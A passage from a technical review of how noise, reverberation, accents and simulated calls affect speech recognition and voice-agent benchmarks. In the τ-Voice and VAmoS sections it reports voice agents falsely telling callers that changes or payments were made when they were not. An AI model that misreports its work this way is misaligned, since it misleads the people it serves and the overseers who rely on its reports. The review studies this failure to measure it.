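*Comparing Open-Source Room Acoustics Simulation Tools* (Dijkman, Hoekstra and Hornikx, 2025) did include a wave-based program among the four it tested, though only up to 355 Hz. None of the four consistently predicted a real room's reverberation time to within the smallest difference people can notice, even with absorption values already adjusted to fit that room. An audible error may not matter to a speech recogniser, and neither study tested Treble's simulator. The evidence for FFASR's rooms therefore comes almost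 entirely from the company that makes them, and the direct check on speech recognition comes from a single site.

### Distant speech that FFASR doesn't cover

FFASR scores only transcription, so it doesn't measure whether a model can answer a question correctly from across the room. *VocalBench* tests spoken conversation with reverberation, using 100 questions in synthetic voices. Across six kinds of moderate damage to the audio, including noise and lost packets, twelve models kept between 57% and 93% of their clean scores on average. Mini-Omni, the weakest on clean speech, kept 84%, while Baichuan-Omni-1.5, the strongest, kept 75%, so these percentages don't show which model answers better in a reverberant room.

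The people recorded for FFASR read prepared sentences one at a time, so the recordings lack the hesitations, interruptions and overlapping speech of a meeting or dinner. Like the LibriSpeech readers, the speakers had no reason to raise their voices.

Every recording has a single channel, although many smart speakers and conference systems combine several microphones to pick out sound from one direction. On REVERB challenge recordings made 2 to 3 metres from the talker, Haeb-Umbach and colleagues report a word error rate of 22.2% for a strong recogniser with one microphone. Adding several microphones and a method for removing reverberation cut it to 6.1%. Those recognisers are old, but a product with a good microphone array could still do much better than its recogniser's FFASR score suggests. The simulated responses already contain the directional information that a test with several microphones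 would need.

The leaderboard also excludes models that run only on their developers' servers, because testing them would mean sending the private audio to those developers. It therefore has no results for the widely used GPT and Gemini audio models.

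## Tests built on human recordings

Testers can record people speaking in a quiet place and degrade the audio afterwards, or record them in a noisy place.

Adding noise after recording lets testers compare a model's results on clean and noisy versions of the same speech. They also know the correct transcript and control the noise level. But, as in *RSA-Bench*, the speakers never heard the noise, and the acoustics of their voices don't match those of the noise.

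Speech recorded in a noisy place avoids both problems. But there is usually no clean version to compare it with, so a high error rate could come from the noise, the speaker's accent or unusual words. The tester also has to estimate the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), and the transcript is less certain because the transcriber has to make out the words through the noise.

### Five kinds of damage in four languages

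WildASR, which Tay and colleagues released in March 2026, degrades human recordings in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Some are read sentences from FLEURS, a public multilingual collection, and others are spontaneous conversations from the MagicData collection. The researchers apply reverberation, a distance of 4 to 16 metres in a simulated room, telephone codecs, clipping and noise gaps. The noise gaps are three or five bursts of steady noise, each 0.2 or 0.4 seconds long, inserted between stretches of speech.

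They tested seven systems, including Whisper, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen2-Audio. The table gives the average error rate on clean speech and the rise in percentage points with each kind of damage:

| | English, read | English, conversation | Chinese, conversation | Japanese, conversation | Korean, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error rate | 4.1% | 19.9% | 14.6% | 19.7% | 19.5% |
| Reverberation | +5.3 | +12.0 | +11.1 | +25.5 | +27.0 |
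| Distance | +11.7 | +6.1 | +8.5 | +13.9 | +20.6 |
| G.711 codec | +6.3 | +0.6 | +2.3 | +9.4 | +5.3 |
| GSM codec | +1.1 | +3.0 | +10.4 | +14.1 | +28.0 |
| Clipping | +11.5 | +10.7 | +22.7 | +32.3 | +27.0 |
| Noise gaps | +2.5 | +67.7 | +10.3 | +118.9 | +121.0 |

Noise gaps raised the word error rate (WER) on English conversation from 19.9% to 87.6%. The noise falls between stretches of speech, so the rise can't come from noise masking the words. In Japanese and Korean the average error rate passed 100%, so systems must have added text that nobody spoke. Even Gemini 3 Pro, which had an error rate of 3.8% on clean read speech across the four languages, reached 61.2% on conversation with noise gaps.

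The added damage may have affected read speech less because its clips are full sentences, while some of the conversational clips are as short as "ah yeah". With so little context, a model may output a plausible phrase instead of what was said. Short clips are difficult even without added damage. On a separate set of English clips with fewer than six words, the systems' error rates ranged from 39% to 74%.

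The size of the rise is less certain than its existence, because Tay and colleagues pool the errors from all the clips and let a model write up to 2,048 tokens per clip. A single transcript that runs to that limit could add more errors than there are words in a hundred ten-word clips. Tay and colleagues also track the 90th percentile of the error rates, which helps to show whether failures are rare or common, but their example uses reverberation rather than noise gaps.

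For read speech they do publish each system's results, and each of the three largest rises in average English WER depends heavily on one system. With distance, the recogniser Nova 2 had a WER of 71.0%, while the other six systems were between 5.1% and 8.9%. Excluding Nova 2 would reduce the average rise from 11.7 points to 2.8 for distance and from 11.5 to 4.4 for clipping. Qwen2-Audio accounts for nearly all of the average rise from the G.711 codec. Its WER reached 48.3%, while the average of the other six rose only from 3.8% to 4.2%.

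Human listeners had an average error rate of 4.7% on samples from the benchmark, so most of the speech is still intelligible. This is good evidence that the worst failures come from the systems rather than from information missing in the audio. But Tay and colleagues don't report human error rates by type of damage, so people may also have struggled with some of the heavily clipped recordings.

The wording of the prompt can affect a model's error rate as much as the sound does. Tay and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for the same transcripts using ten different prompts. The standard deviation of the error rate across prompts was at most 0.6 points on English speech but 46.1 points on Chinese child speech. A difference between two languages measured with one prompt could therefore come partly from the prompt.

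### Human and synthetic voices

Many benchmarks save money by using synthetic speech instead of recording people. To see what this misses, Tay and colleagues took transcripts of recordings of English-speaking children and had a speech synthesiser produce the same words. Whisper Large V3 got 3.7% of the words wrong in the synthetic speech and 21.7% in the children's recordings. All seven systems tested got at least 18.2% of the words wrong in the children's recordings.

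The researchers listened to samples and found that the synthetic speech had roughly the right pitch but lacked the hesitations and unsteady articulation of real children. The real recordings may also differ because they carry the effects of a room and microphone, which a synthesiser's clean signal lacks.

Children's speech is an extreme case, but human speech isn't always harder than synthetic speech. Whisper's error rate on English speakers aged 50 and over was 0.2%.

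The comparison gives strong reason to be cautious about clean baselines in benchmarks that use synthetic voices, such as *TELEVAL*. It is weaker evidence about sensitivity to noise, because neither version had noise added. Models might lose fewer points in noise on synthetic speech because it is so clear, or they might lose just as many from a higher starting score. Testing both versions at several SNRs would show which.

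### How people speak in noise

In a noisy place, people automatically speak louder. They usually also raise their pitch, lengthen their vowels and put relatively more energy into high frequencies. This is the Lombard effect, which the French doctor Étienne Lombard described in 1911.

A tester can imitate the extra loudness by choosing a higher SNR, but the other changes are harder to add afterwards and could raise or lower a model's score. At the same SNR, listeners usually understand Lombard speech better than ordinary speech, partly because more of its energy lies in the frequency range of consonants. A model trained mainly on calm speech may benefit less, and a person who shouts over a passing bus may also speak less clearly.

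Human recordings lack the Lombard effect if the people were in a quiet room, as the readers in LibriSpeech and FFASR were. A tester could have people wear open headphones that play the noise while they talk in a quiet room, and record only their voices. That would capture the effect and still leave a clean recording to mix with the same noise at any level.

### Noise levels in daily life

People speak up and move closer to each other in noise, so conversations rarely take place at the signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) used in the harshest benchmarks. For *Estimation of Signal-to-Noise Ratios in Realistic Sound Scenarios*, Smeds, Wolters and Rung (2015) asked 20 hearing-aid users to record situations from their daily lives over three or four days. Each person made about 17 recordings, totaling 84 minutes on average. Very few recordings had an SNR near or below 0 dB, and the average for speech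 in babble was about 5 dB.

These recordings contain speech and noise together, so the researchers compared segments in which somebody was talking with nearby segments of noise alone. The powers of unrelated sounds add up, which gives a simple estimate:

SNR = 10·log₁₀( (P_both − P_noise) / P_noise )

P_both is the average power while somebody is talking, and P_noise is the power of the noise alone. If P_both is four times P_noise, the speech has three times the power of the noise and the SNR is 4.8 dB.

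The estimate gets worse as the speech gets fainter. At −10 dB, speech adds only 10% to the noise power, so a 10% drop in the noise between the two segments would hide it completely. Smeds and colleagues found that estimates were more uncertain at very low SNRs and in noise that fluctuated a lot. *A method for realistic, conversational signal-to-noise ratio estimation* describes a way to reduce this problem, in which the talker wears a microphone on the cheek and a second microphone near the listener picks up the noise.

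If the energies in *RSA-Bench* are matched as described, its mixtures have signal-to-noise ratios from 0 to −6 dB, so even the mildest would be about 5 dB noisier than the average babble that these hearing-aid users recorded. This difference matters because babble in *TELEVAL* lowered average accuracy by one point at 10 dB but by 13 points at 0 dB.

The 5 dB figure is a useful starting point for a test, but it doesn't describe every use of an audio model. Hearing-aid users may avoid loud places more than other people do. The measurements also come from conversations between people, who can move closer or repeat themselves. A phone held near the mouth would usually pick up clearer speech than a listener at the same table would hear, and a smart speaker across the room would pick up less clear speech.

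### The same sentences live and simulated

The CHiME-3 recordings from noisy public places, and their simulated copies, come from a 2015 speech recognition challenge. Twelve people read newspaper sentences aloud while holding a tablet with six microphones 20 to 50 centimetres away. They also wore a microphone close to the mouth (Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues, 2017, *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches*).

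For each live recording in the development and test sets, the organisers built a simulated one:

1. They filtered the signal from the close microphone to estimate the speech that reached the tablet, and subtracted it from the tablet's recording to leave the noise.
2. They took a recording of the same sentence made in a soundproof booth.
3. They delayed the booth speech by the right amount for each microphone, following the talker's movements in the live recording.
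4. They added the estimated noise at the SNR of the live recording.

The way people spoke could also change in this comparison, so it covers more than the one in FFASR's measured office, which used the same dry speech for both versions. The simulation leaves out reflections, differences between the microphones and microphone faults.

The next table shows word error rates for two older recognisers from Vincent and colleagues and for Whisper Large-V2. The Whisper results are for CHiME-4, a later challenge built on the CHiME-3 data, and come from *Large Language Models Are Efficient Learners of Noise-Robust Speech Recognition* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

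| Recogniser | Development, live | Development, simulated | Test, live | Test, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older recogniser, one microphone | 16.1% | 14.3% | 33.4% | 21.5% |
| Older recogniser, several microphones combined | 10.7% | 12.6% | 20.2% | 23.9% |
| Whisper Large-V2 | 10.6% | 12.4% | 12.6% | 15.4% |

With one microphone, the older recogniser did far worse on the live test recordings than on the simulated ones. Vincent and colleagues attributed this mostly to the talkers. Those in the test set spoke less intelligibly in noisy places than in the booth, while those in the development set were about equally intelligible in both. The twelve talkers were split across the training, development and test sets, so each result depends on just a few voices. Showing how much speaking in noise usually affects recognition would require more talkers.

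For Whisper, the simulated recordings were harder in both sets. So whether simulated recordings are harder than real ones depends partly on the recogniser. Whisper's varied training data may have prepared it for people talking in real noise. The simulated noise may also contain traces of the live talker's voice, since the subtraction in the first step is imperfect. The recogniser would then receive faint fragments of the same sentence spoken at slightly different times. Combining microphones would do little to remove those fragments, because they come from the talker's direction. That would fit the second row of the table. Neither paper tests this explanation.

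Simulation can also make a remedy look more effective than it is. One method of combining microphone signals keeps sound from the talker's direction and suppresses everything else. On the development set, it cut the error rate on simulated speech from 18.7% to 10.8%, but on live speech only from 18.7% to 18.2%. Reflections in the live recordings changed the apparent direction of the voice, so the method cancelled part of the speech. The simulation had no reflections, so this problem did not occur there. Most of the other methods that Vincent and colleagues reviewed gave similar improvements on both kinds of recording.

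### Recordings from videos and conversations

The more recent *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, released in July 2026 by Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, uses speech that already contains background noise. It tested 40 speech recognition systems on human recordings with accents, emotion, background audio and conversation. The researchers work for Hume AI, which develops voice models.

The background-audio set has 460 clips from online videos, about 40 minutes in total. Of these, 315 have noise and 145 have music. The ten best systems had word error rates between 2.6% and 4.0% with music and between 12.5% and 19.5% with noise. The median across all systems was 4.8% with music and 20.5% with noise. CrisperWhisper had an error rate of 7.3% with music and 57.2% with noise.

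Ayllon and colleagues conclude that systems can largely separate music from speech but can't do the same with babble, because babble also contains speech. The results only partly support this. The noise clips include traffic as well as crowds and restaurants, and the researchers don't report babble separately. The music and noise clips also contain different people saying different things, probably at different SNRs. Video makers often record a voice in quiet and add soft music later, whereas street noise enters the microphone along with the voice. The music clips may therefore be easier mainly because the music is quieter.

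These figures measure performance in noise, but without matched clean clips they can't show how much the noise affected it. Measuring each clip's SNR and comparing music with noise at similar levels would make the explanation easier to judge. The transcripts also add some uncertainty. At least three people corrected each one, but they started from a model's transcript and may have accepted its guess where noise hid a word.

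The conversation set is much larger, with 14,142 segments and 15.4 hours of speech between pairs of people. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest word error rate, 6.5%, and the tenth-best system had 8.8%. Ayllon and colleagues say the set includes overlapping speech and competing talkers in the background, but they give each system only one score for the whole set. The low error rates could mean that the systems cope well with overlap or that little of the speech overlaps. The conversations were recorded on a two-channel platform, so if each person has a channel, the researchers could score the overlapping speech separately.

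The four test sets are private, and Ayllon and colleagues give good reasons for this. They tested 11 systems for signs of fitting to public benchmarks. In one test, they silenced names and numbers in the audio and checked whether the systems still wrote them down. In another, they took recordings with incorrect official transcripts from VoxPopuli, a public collection, and checked whether the systems repeated the mistakes. Most of the systems showed signs of fitting in at least one test.

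Memorised transcripts are a particular problem for noise tests because a model that remembers a sentence can complete it correctly even if noise covers half the words, which would make it look more robust than it is. *RSA-Bench* and *AHELM* take speech from LibriSpeech, which is public, and WildASR takes some from FLEURS, which is also public. A simple check would be to silence a few unpredictable words in those recordings and see whether the models still produce them.

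### Can an average predict performance in real noise?

Recordings from noisy places are expensive to collect and transcribe, so it would be useful to estimate performance on them from ordinary test sets. Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, found that a model's average word error rate over several public test sets was a good guide to its performance on real noisy speech. They trained the same type of recogniser on five public collections separately, on all five together, and on all five with added noise and reverberation. They tested each version on an in-house collection of public social media videos and on CHiME-6, a set of conversations in homes recorded with distant microphones.

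The table gives the word error rates without a separate language model. The video column averages their clean, noisy and extreme sets.

| Training data | Average of public tests | Videos | CHiME-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five collections | 6.6% | 23.8% | 56.9% |
| All five, with added noise | 6.8% | 23.3% | 51.7% |
| LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 17.4% | 38.8% | 79.6% |
| TED-LIUM (talks) | 20.0% | 33.4% | 70.5% |
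| Telephone conversations | 20.6% | 35.8% | 67.0% |
| Common Voice (read sentences) | 31.2% | 69.8% | 77.9% |
| *Wall Street Journal* (read news) | 50.4% | 73.2% | 95.8% |

The average across the public tests separates good models from bad ones, and it accounts for 86% of the variation in the seven models' video results (r² = 0.86). But it is unreliable for models with similar averages. Among the three in the middle of the table, the model trained on LibriSpeech had the best average but the worst results on both the videos and CHiME-6. Its average was higher partly because the public tests include LibriSpeech itself, where it had an advantage.

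The evidence that several test sets are better than one is also weak. Results on TED-LIUM alone predicted the video results with an r² of 0.9, compared with 0.2 for Common Voice. When Likhomanenko and colleagues combined the test sets in one regression, they had seven variables and only six models, so a perfect fit was guaranteed. When they penalised unnecessary variables, only TED-LIUM received a significant positive weight. They acknowledge that a larger study with more kinds of model would give a firmer answer.

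The average score on public test sets may predict less now than it did for Likhomanenko and colleagues. Ayllon and colleagues report that error rates on clean benchmarks don't reliably predict performance in noise or conversation, though they don't publish a correlation. ElevenLabs Scribe ranked first on their accent, emotion and background-audio sets but third on conversation. Likhomanenko and colleagues also knew exactly what their models had been trained on, whereas developers may now be fitting their systems to the public test sets.

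Ayllon and colleagues could use their existing results to run a much larger version of the test. They scored 40 systems with the same scripts as the Hugging Face Open ASR Leaderboard, which ranks recognisers on public test sets. For the systems that are also on the leaderboard, they could compare each system's leaderboard average with its error rate on their noise clips.

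## Voice agents in noisy conversations

Unlike a model in a transcription test, a voice agent has to continue the conversation after it mishears a word, and an early mistake can make the rest of the call fail. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, give the example of a customer who phones to change an account. Because of background noise and an unfamiliar accent, the agent mishears the customer's name and the identity check fails. The agent then can't change the address or exchange an order, even if it would have handled those requests correctly.

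### How one misheard name blocks a call

Suppose an agent gets a caller through the identity check with probability a, and completes everything after it with probability r. The chance of a successful call is

a · r

If a is 80% and r is 70%, 56% of calls succeed. If the agent asks for the name again after a failure, and the two attempts are independent, the chance of passing the check rises to 96% (1 − 0.2²), and 67% of calls succeed. But if the same accent or noise causes the same mistake again, asking again doesn't help.

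In simulated calls, Ray and colleagues told their agents to ask callers to spell out names and email addresses, but the agents often still got them wrong. Spelling removes the context that helps a listener guess a word, and every letter has to be right. At 97% accuracy per letter, an agent would get a ten-letter name right only about 74% of the time.

*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia et al., 2026) measured the word error rate on spoken credentials, the details callers give to prove who they are. Five commercial systems averaged 17.1% over a simulated noisy phone line. GPT-Realtime-2.1 had the lowest rate, 10.4%, and its smaller version had 20.2%. These rates are high for credentials, which an agent has to get exactly right before it can do anything else.

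### How τ-Voice simulates a call

*τ-Voice*, released in March 2026, has 278 customer-service tasks: 114 in retail, 114 in telecoms and 50 for an airline. They come from an existing text benchmark, so researchers can compare a voice agent with a text agent on the same task. GPT-4.1 writes the caller's lines, and a speech synthesiser reads them aloud. The caller and the agent exchange audio in 200-millisecond slices, which lets them talk over each other.

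In the clean condition, the caller has one of two American voices and never interrupts. The realistic condition uses five other voices, lets the caller interrupt or murmur "mm-hmm", and adds the following:

| Effect | Setting |
|---|---|
| Background noise (people talking, TV news, streets) | 15 dB SNR, drifting by up to 3 dB either way |
| Bursts (dog barks, ringing phones, car horns) | about one a minute, at −5 to +10 dB |
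| Lost frames | 2% on average; each loss removes 150 milliseconds |
| Muffling | 20% of utterances |
| Coughs, sneezes and remarks to somebody else | 0.7 a minute |

Both conditions pass the caller's voice through the G.711 telephone codec, so the difference between them doesn't include the effect of phone coding.

At the end of the call, a program compares the company's database with the state it should be in, and a language model checks that the agent told the caller what the task required. The database check is needed because agents sometimes report work they haven't done. In one call, a customer wanted an easier jigsaw puzzle and a corrected address, which required four changes to the records. The agent made only one, correcting the address in her profile. It falsely told her that it had also corrected the addresses on her orders, and it never exchanged the puzzle.

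### Clean and realistic calls

The table gives the share of tasks that each company's agent completed in a single attempt:

| Agent | Clean speech | Realistic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 35% |
| Google | 31% | 26% |

GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in text. Most of the gap between text and voice therefore appears even on clean speech, and realistic conditions widen it by 5 to 14 points. Part of the clean-speech gap comes from reasoning rather than hearing, because GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers and a live voice agent has little time to do so. GPT-4.1, a text model without that reasoning, completed 54%, about the same as the best voice agent on clean speech.

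Ray and colleagues added noise, turn-taking and accents separately to the retail tasks to see which part of the realistic condition reduced performance. The noise condition also included the lost frames and muffling, and the turn-taking condition included the coughs and asides as well as interruptions.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
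| Noise | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| Turn-taking | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| Accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| All three | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Noise lowered task completion by 4 points on average, turn-taking by 7 and accents by 10. A drop of 4 points is about five of the 114 retail calls, which is within the variation between runs. On clean speech, OpenAI's agent completed 71% of tasks in the run shown here but averaged 67.5% over two runs, so the other run must have been about 64%. The evidence is much stronger for the drop from clean to fully realistic calls, which was statistically significant for all three agents over the two runs.

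The loss was also small because the noise was mild. At 15 dB the background has about 3% of the energy of the speech, and even the slightly louder babble in *TELEVAL*'s mildest test did little harm. The ablation provides little evidence about callers in noisier places, such as those with babble like that in the hearing-aid recordings of Smeds and colleagues.

Ray and colleagues also looked for the first serious mistake in each of 48 failed realistic calls, all on tasks that most of the agents completed with clean speech. The agent misheard something in 16 of them and made a logical error, such as changing the wrong item, in another 16. The simulated caller was at fault in five. Some of the logical errors might have happened with clean speech too, since the agents also failed many clean calls.

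### Why the separate losses don't add up

For OpenAI's agent, the three separate losses add up to 29 points, but the loss under all three conditions together is 26 points. One reason is that a call can only fail once. If an accent has already made the agent fail the identity check, a later interruption can't make that call fail again.

If the three factors act independently, each removes a share of the calls that would otherwise have succeeded, so the shares that survive multiply:

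S = S₀ · (S_noise / S₀) · (S_turns / S₀) · (S_accents / S₀)

S₀ is the clean success rate, and each other term is the success rate with one factor added. For OpenAI's agent, this gives 71% × 0.94 × 0.80 × 0.84, or 45%, which matches the measured result. For Google's, it gives 29%, compared with a measured 30%.

The formula predicts 31% for xAI's agent, but the agent scored 39%. That is also 9 points higher than its score with accents alone, so if the difference is real, noise and interruptions helped it. Interruptions may sometimes help by letting a caller correct the agent early, and this agent scored 4 points higher with turn-taking added. Chance could also account for much of the difference, because scores can vary a lot between runs.

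One factor can also worsen the effect of another. A listener who finds an accent difficult needs more of the sound to recognise a word, so noise that would be harmless with a familiar voice could cause errors. The combined result would then fall below the formula's prediction. No agent shows that pattern here, but the noise was too mild for a good test. Testing each pair of factors, with several runs of each, would show whether they interact.

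### Accents from a speech synthesiser

xAI's agent lost 18 points with the accented voices and Google's lost one. If that difference held for real callers, many people would get much worse service from one agent than from the other.

The effect of accent is hard to judge because the voices also differ in age, speaking rate and apparent distance. Ray and colleagues created the five voices by giving a synthesiser a written description of each caller. One is a man from Dhaka who speaks slowly and whose voice "sounds like it is coming from far away", another is a woman from Sichuan who talks fast, and a third is an American woman in her eighties. A single voice that an agent handles badly could also produce much of the loss.

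Quiet speech may be another problem, because voice agents use a detector to decide when somebody is speaking, and a quiet voice may not trigger it. When Bhosale and colleagues left the detector's threshold at its default of 0.5, one of their synthetic voices got no response in 27 sessions, and calls with another succeeded once in 77 runs. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 largely solved the problem. Without that check, the researchers could easily have mistaken the failures for trouble with an accent.

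The ablation is good evidence that the three agents respond differently to this set of voices, but only weak evidence of how they would respond to people from Dhaka or Sichuan. Ray and colleagues call the accent results indicative. A stronger test would record several people with each accent, match their loudness and report the results by speaker. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) already uses real speech in tasks of this kind, pairing recordings of people who hesitate and correct themselves with requests that need several tool calls in a row.

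### Noise in a single tool call

A tool call is an instruction that an agent sends to other software, such as an order to transfer money. It names the tool and gives its arguments, such as the amount and the account. Testing one call at a time measures how often noise causes the initial mistake, separately from the consequences that build up over a conversation.

In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) turned two written tool-calling benchmarks into synthetic speech and kept the original correct answers. They added recorded noise from cars, cafés, kitchens and other places at signal-to-noise ratios of 20, 15, 10 and 5 dB. Qwen3-Omni, the only model they tested in noise, lost only a little accuracy as the noise got louder.

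The noise may not have been very challenging. On speech from one of the three synthesisers, Whisper's word error rate was 4.8% without noise, 7.3% at 20 dB and 7.2% at 5 dB. Noise energy rose about thirtyfold from 20 dB to 5 dB without causing more errors, and the pattern was the same for the other two synthesisers. Much of the noise in a car or bus is low-pitched rumble, which leaves consonants fairly clear. That could explain part of the result, but not why errors rose at 20 dB and then stopped rising. The study shows that one model can handle speech that remains easy to recognise.

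*Audio2Tool* (2026) reports a significant decline in tool calling with babble, mechanical hum and sudden noises. It tested signal-to-noise ratios of 15, 5 and −5 dB, so its tests included much louder noise, as well as competing voices. The louder noise alone could explain the difference between the two results, so they are compatible.

Laskar and colleagues examined the errors models made on requests they handled correctly in writing but not when spoken. In 57% of these errors for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the model chose the right tool and filled in the right fields, but with incorrect or incomplete values. The share was 54% for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 40% for Qwen3-Omni. Such errors, like a misheard amount or street number, are dangerous because the tool call is otherwise valid and the software will usually carry it out.

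In another 26% to 37% of cases, the model made the wrong decision about whether to use a tool, an error that better speech recognition might not fix.

### Results for newer voice models

Voice agents have improved quickly since the first *τ-Voice* results. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports in *𝜏-voice* that the best score rose from 30% for an August 2025 OpenAI model to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026, about 79% of the best text score. Sierra gives no matching score on clean audio for the newer model, so the improvement could come from better reasoning, better hearing or both.

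*DUPLEXWORLD*, from August 2026, compares clean and realistic audio on newer models, but only for one kind of task. It includes simulated calls in banking, insurance, travel, healthcare and logistics, plus a task called Pathfinding. The best of five systems, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, completed 49% of the tasks overall.

In Pathfinding, the agent guides a pedestrian through a grid of streets by phone. It has a map and an approximate position but doesn't know which way the person is facing. To succeed, it must get them to the right entrance by a reasonably short route. Each system made 45 calls on a clean phone line and 45 with noise, lost frames, muffling and interruptions. Averaging the results over the three types of route gives:

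| System | Clean | Realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 47% | 49% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 42% | 53% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1-mini | 13% | 9% |
| Nova 2 Sonic | 0% | 0% |

The systems completed 60 of the 225 clean calls and 59 of the realistic ones. Each system's score in each condition is based on 45 calls and is uncertain by up to about 13 points in either direction, so the comparison could miss a moderate loss or gain for any one system. Bhosale and colleagues also don't set the noise to a stated SNR.

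The agent can recover from mishearing in this task because it can check the walker's position with a tool, and the walker can read out another street sign if the agent misses one. The five office-based settings depend on spoken credentials, and a misheard account number has no such backup. Those settings would probably be more sensitive to noise, but Bhosale and colleagues ran them only in realistic conditions.

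How a test simulates its callers can affect a voice agent's success rate more than the noise does. When Bhosale and colleagues changed only the language model that played the caller, GPT-Realtime-2.1's success rate ranged from 27% to 58%. A comparison between clean and noisy calls is therefore meaningful only if the same model plays the caller in both.

### A television in the background

The largest effect of background sound on newer models comes from Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*. They tested 14 voice systems on 100 calls to an electricity company, with two to four requests in each call. Each system attempted every call three times with different backgrounds. Over all the systems, the completion rates were:

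| Background | Calls completed |
|---|---|
| None | 38.7% |
| Street noise | 41.4% |
| Café chatter | 27.4% |
| Television | 8.6% |

The background was very quiet. Meyer and colleagues set its energy to 0.3% of a reference level for speech. If the caller's voice was at that level, the SNR was

10·log₁₀( 1 / 0.003 ) = 25 dB

Nine of the 14 systems completed fewer than 5% of the calls with a television playing at 25 dB SNR. At that level, the television is too quiet to mask much of what the caller says. The failures seem to come from confusion about who was speaking, since in the call records agents mistook the broadcast for the caller, answered it, or stopped their own replies when the presenter spoke. The recording had regular gaps, which may have made each new burst of speech seem like another turn in the conversation. Neither the SNR alone nor a transcription test on a single utterance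 would have revealed this problem.

*τ-Voice* also uses television news as a background, and at a higher level, but its noise condition lowered scores by only 4 points. The two studies differ in systems, tasks and recordings, and the *τ-Voice* figure pools television with street noise and other sounds. Sorting those calls by background would show whether television was unusually harmful there too. Meyer and colleagues ran some systems without noise reduction, so those models might do better in a carefully configured product.

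The small advantage of street noise over silence is probably due to chance or to slight differences in the mix of tasks, since each task was tried with only three of the four backgrounds. Neither could plausibly explain the 30-point drop with television.

The benchmark also shows how software can stop a misheard name from blocking a call. Its identity check accepts names that sound alike if they start with the same letter. Of roughly 1,140 successful calls, 336 passed the check only because of this rule. Without it, the agents would have had to ask again or give up. However, looser matching makes it easier to impersonate someone, and the rule still rejects "Kamila" for "Camila".

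Callers are poor judges of whether an agent has succeeded. The simulated callers considered their goal met in 2,072 calls, but 54% of those calls failed the check of what the agent had said and done. An agent can say it has recorded a payment when it hasn't, and the caller can't see the error. This may partly explain why some scores elsewhere are much higher. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, gives Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 a success rate of 94.7% in live conversations, while the same model completed 44.7% of the electricity calls. According to the firm's *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, the live conversations cover simpler requests, such as booking a dental appointment or ordering a takeaway, so the difference in difficulty probably matters too.

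### Scoring recovery with TRACE

When an agent can't make out a word, the best response is often to ask. A test that checks only the final result can't distinguish an agent that asked from one that guessed correctly or one that made a mistake and later fixed it. In *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (September 2026), Ivry, Chang and colleagues propose a workflow called TRACE to separate these cases, but they haven't yet tried it on real agents.

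The name stands for the five steps:

1. Task: define the goal, the forbidden actions and the limits on time and turns.
2. Recording: choose the original speech and mark the words that matter.
3. Acoustics: damage a copy of the recording and check what information remains.
4. Comparison: give both versions to the same agent, with fresh conversations and the same rules for the user's replies.
5. Effects: score completion, forbidden actions, recovery and the user's effort.

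In the worked example, a user says, "Please send a package to fifteen Oak Street." The damaged copy has silence in place of "fifteen", and nothing else reveals the number, so the agent must ask for it. The agent is not allowed to guess the number or place a wrong order, even one that it later cancels. Ordinary noise may leave the number audible, which could make a question unnecessary.

Ivry and colleagues then invent results for ten recordings of the request, each tried in both versions:

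| What happens | Original | Number removed | Goal reached | Forbidden action | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders correctly at once | 9 | 0 | yes | no | 0 |
| Orders wrongly, then fixes it after the user objects | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | 1 |
| Asks, gets the number and orders correctly | 0 | 6 | yes | no | 1 |
| Asks, but the user gives up | 0 | 2 | no | no | 1 |
| Guesses the number correctly | 0 | 2 | yes | yes | 0 |

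A call succeeds only if the agent reaches the goal without a forbidden action. With the original audio, all ten calls reach the goal, but one includes a wrong order, so the success rate is 90%. With the number removed, eight calls reach the goal, but two of them rely on a guess, so the success rate is 60%. Removing the number therefore lowers the success rate by 30 points. If the score counted only whether the right package was finally on its way, the drop would be 20 points, from 100% to 80%.

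The share of calls with a forbidden action rises from one in ten to two in ten. Users need an average of 0.8 extra turns, up from 0.1, because eight of the ten have to answer a question. That extra effort can matter to a caller even when the order is correct.

The recovery rate is the share of attempts to get or correct information that end with the agent using that information to continue the task. In the damaged condition, the agent asks eight times and recovers six times, a rate of 75%. Its two guesses don't count as attempts, so an agent can guess recklessly and still have a high recovery rate. An agent that asked once, recovered, and guessed in the other nine calls would have a recovery rate of 100% and a success rate of 10%. The recovery rate is therefore useful only alongside the number of forbidden actions.

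Ten recordings would also be too few for a real test. At least three must have changed from success to failure, but if the damage had no effect and each change was equally likely to go either way, three changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

TRACE covers mistakes of timing and attention as well as missed words. If a user says "fifty, sorry, fifteen", an agent that acts too early sends the package to the wrong house even though it heard every word. If a bystander says "fifty", the agent may follow the bystander instead of the user, much as the electricity company's agents followed the television. Scoring every action in the call would catch both errors, even if the agent later reversed them.

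The main weakness of the worked example is that the user's replies have no added damage. In a noisy place, the answer to "What is the street number?" comes through the same noise as the original request, and the agents in *τ-Voice* often failed when callers repeated or spelled out their details. If noise spoiled two of the six helpful replies in the example, and the agents didn't ask again, the success rate would fall from 60% to 40%. Ivry and colleagues acknowledge that damaging only the first instruction may miss such failures. Running the damaged condition twice, once with clean replies and once with noisy ones, would separate whether an agent asks from whether it understands the answer.

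## Experiments with denoising, training and prompting

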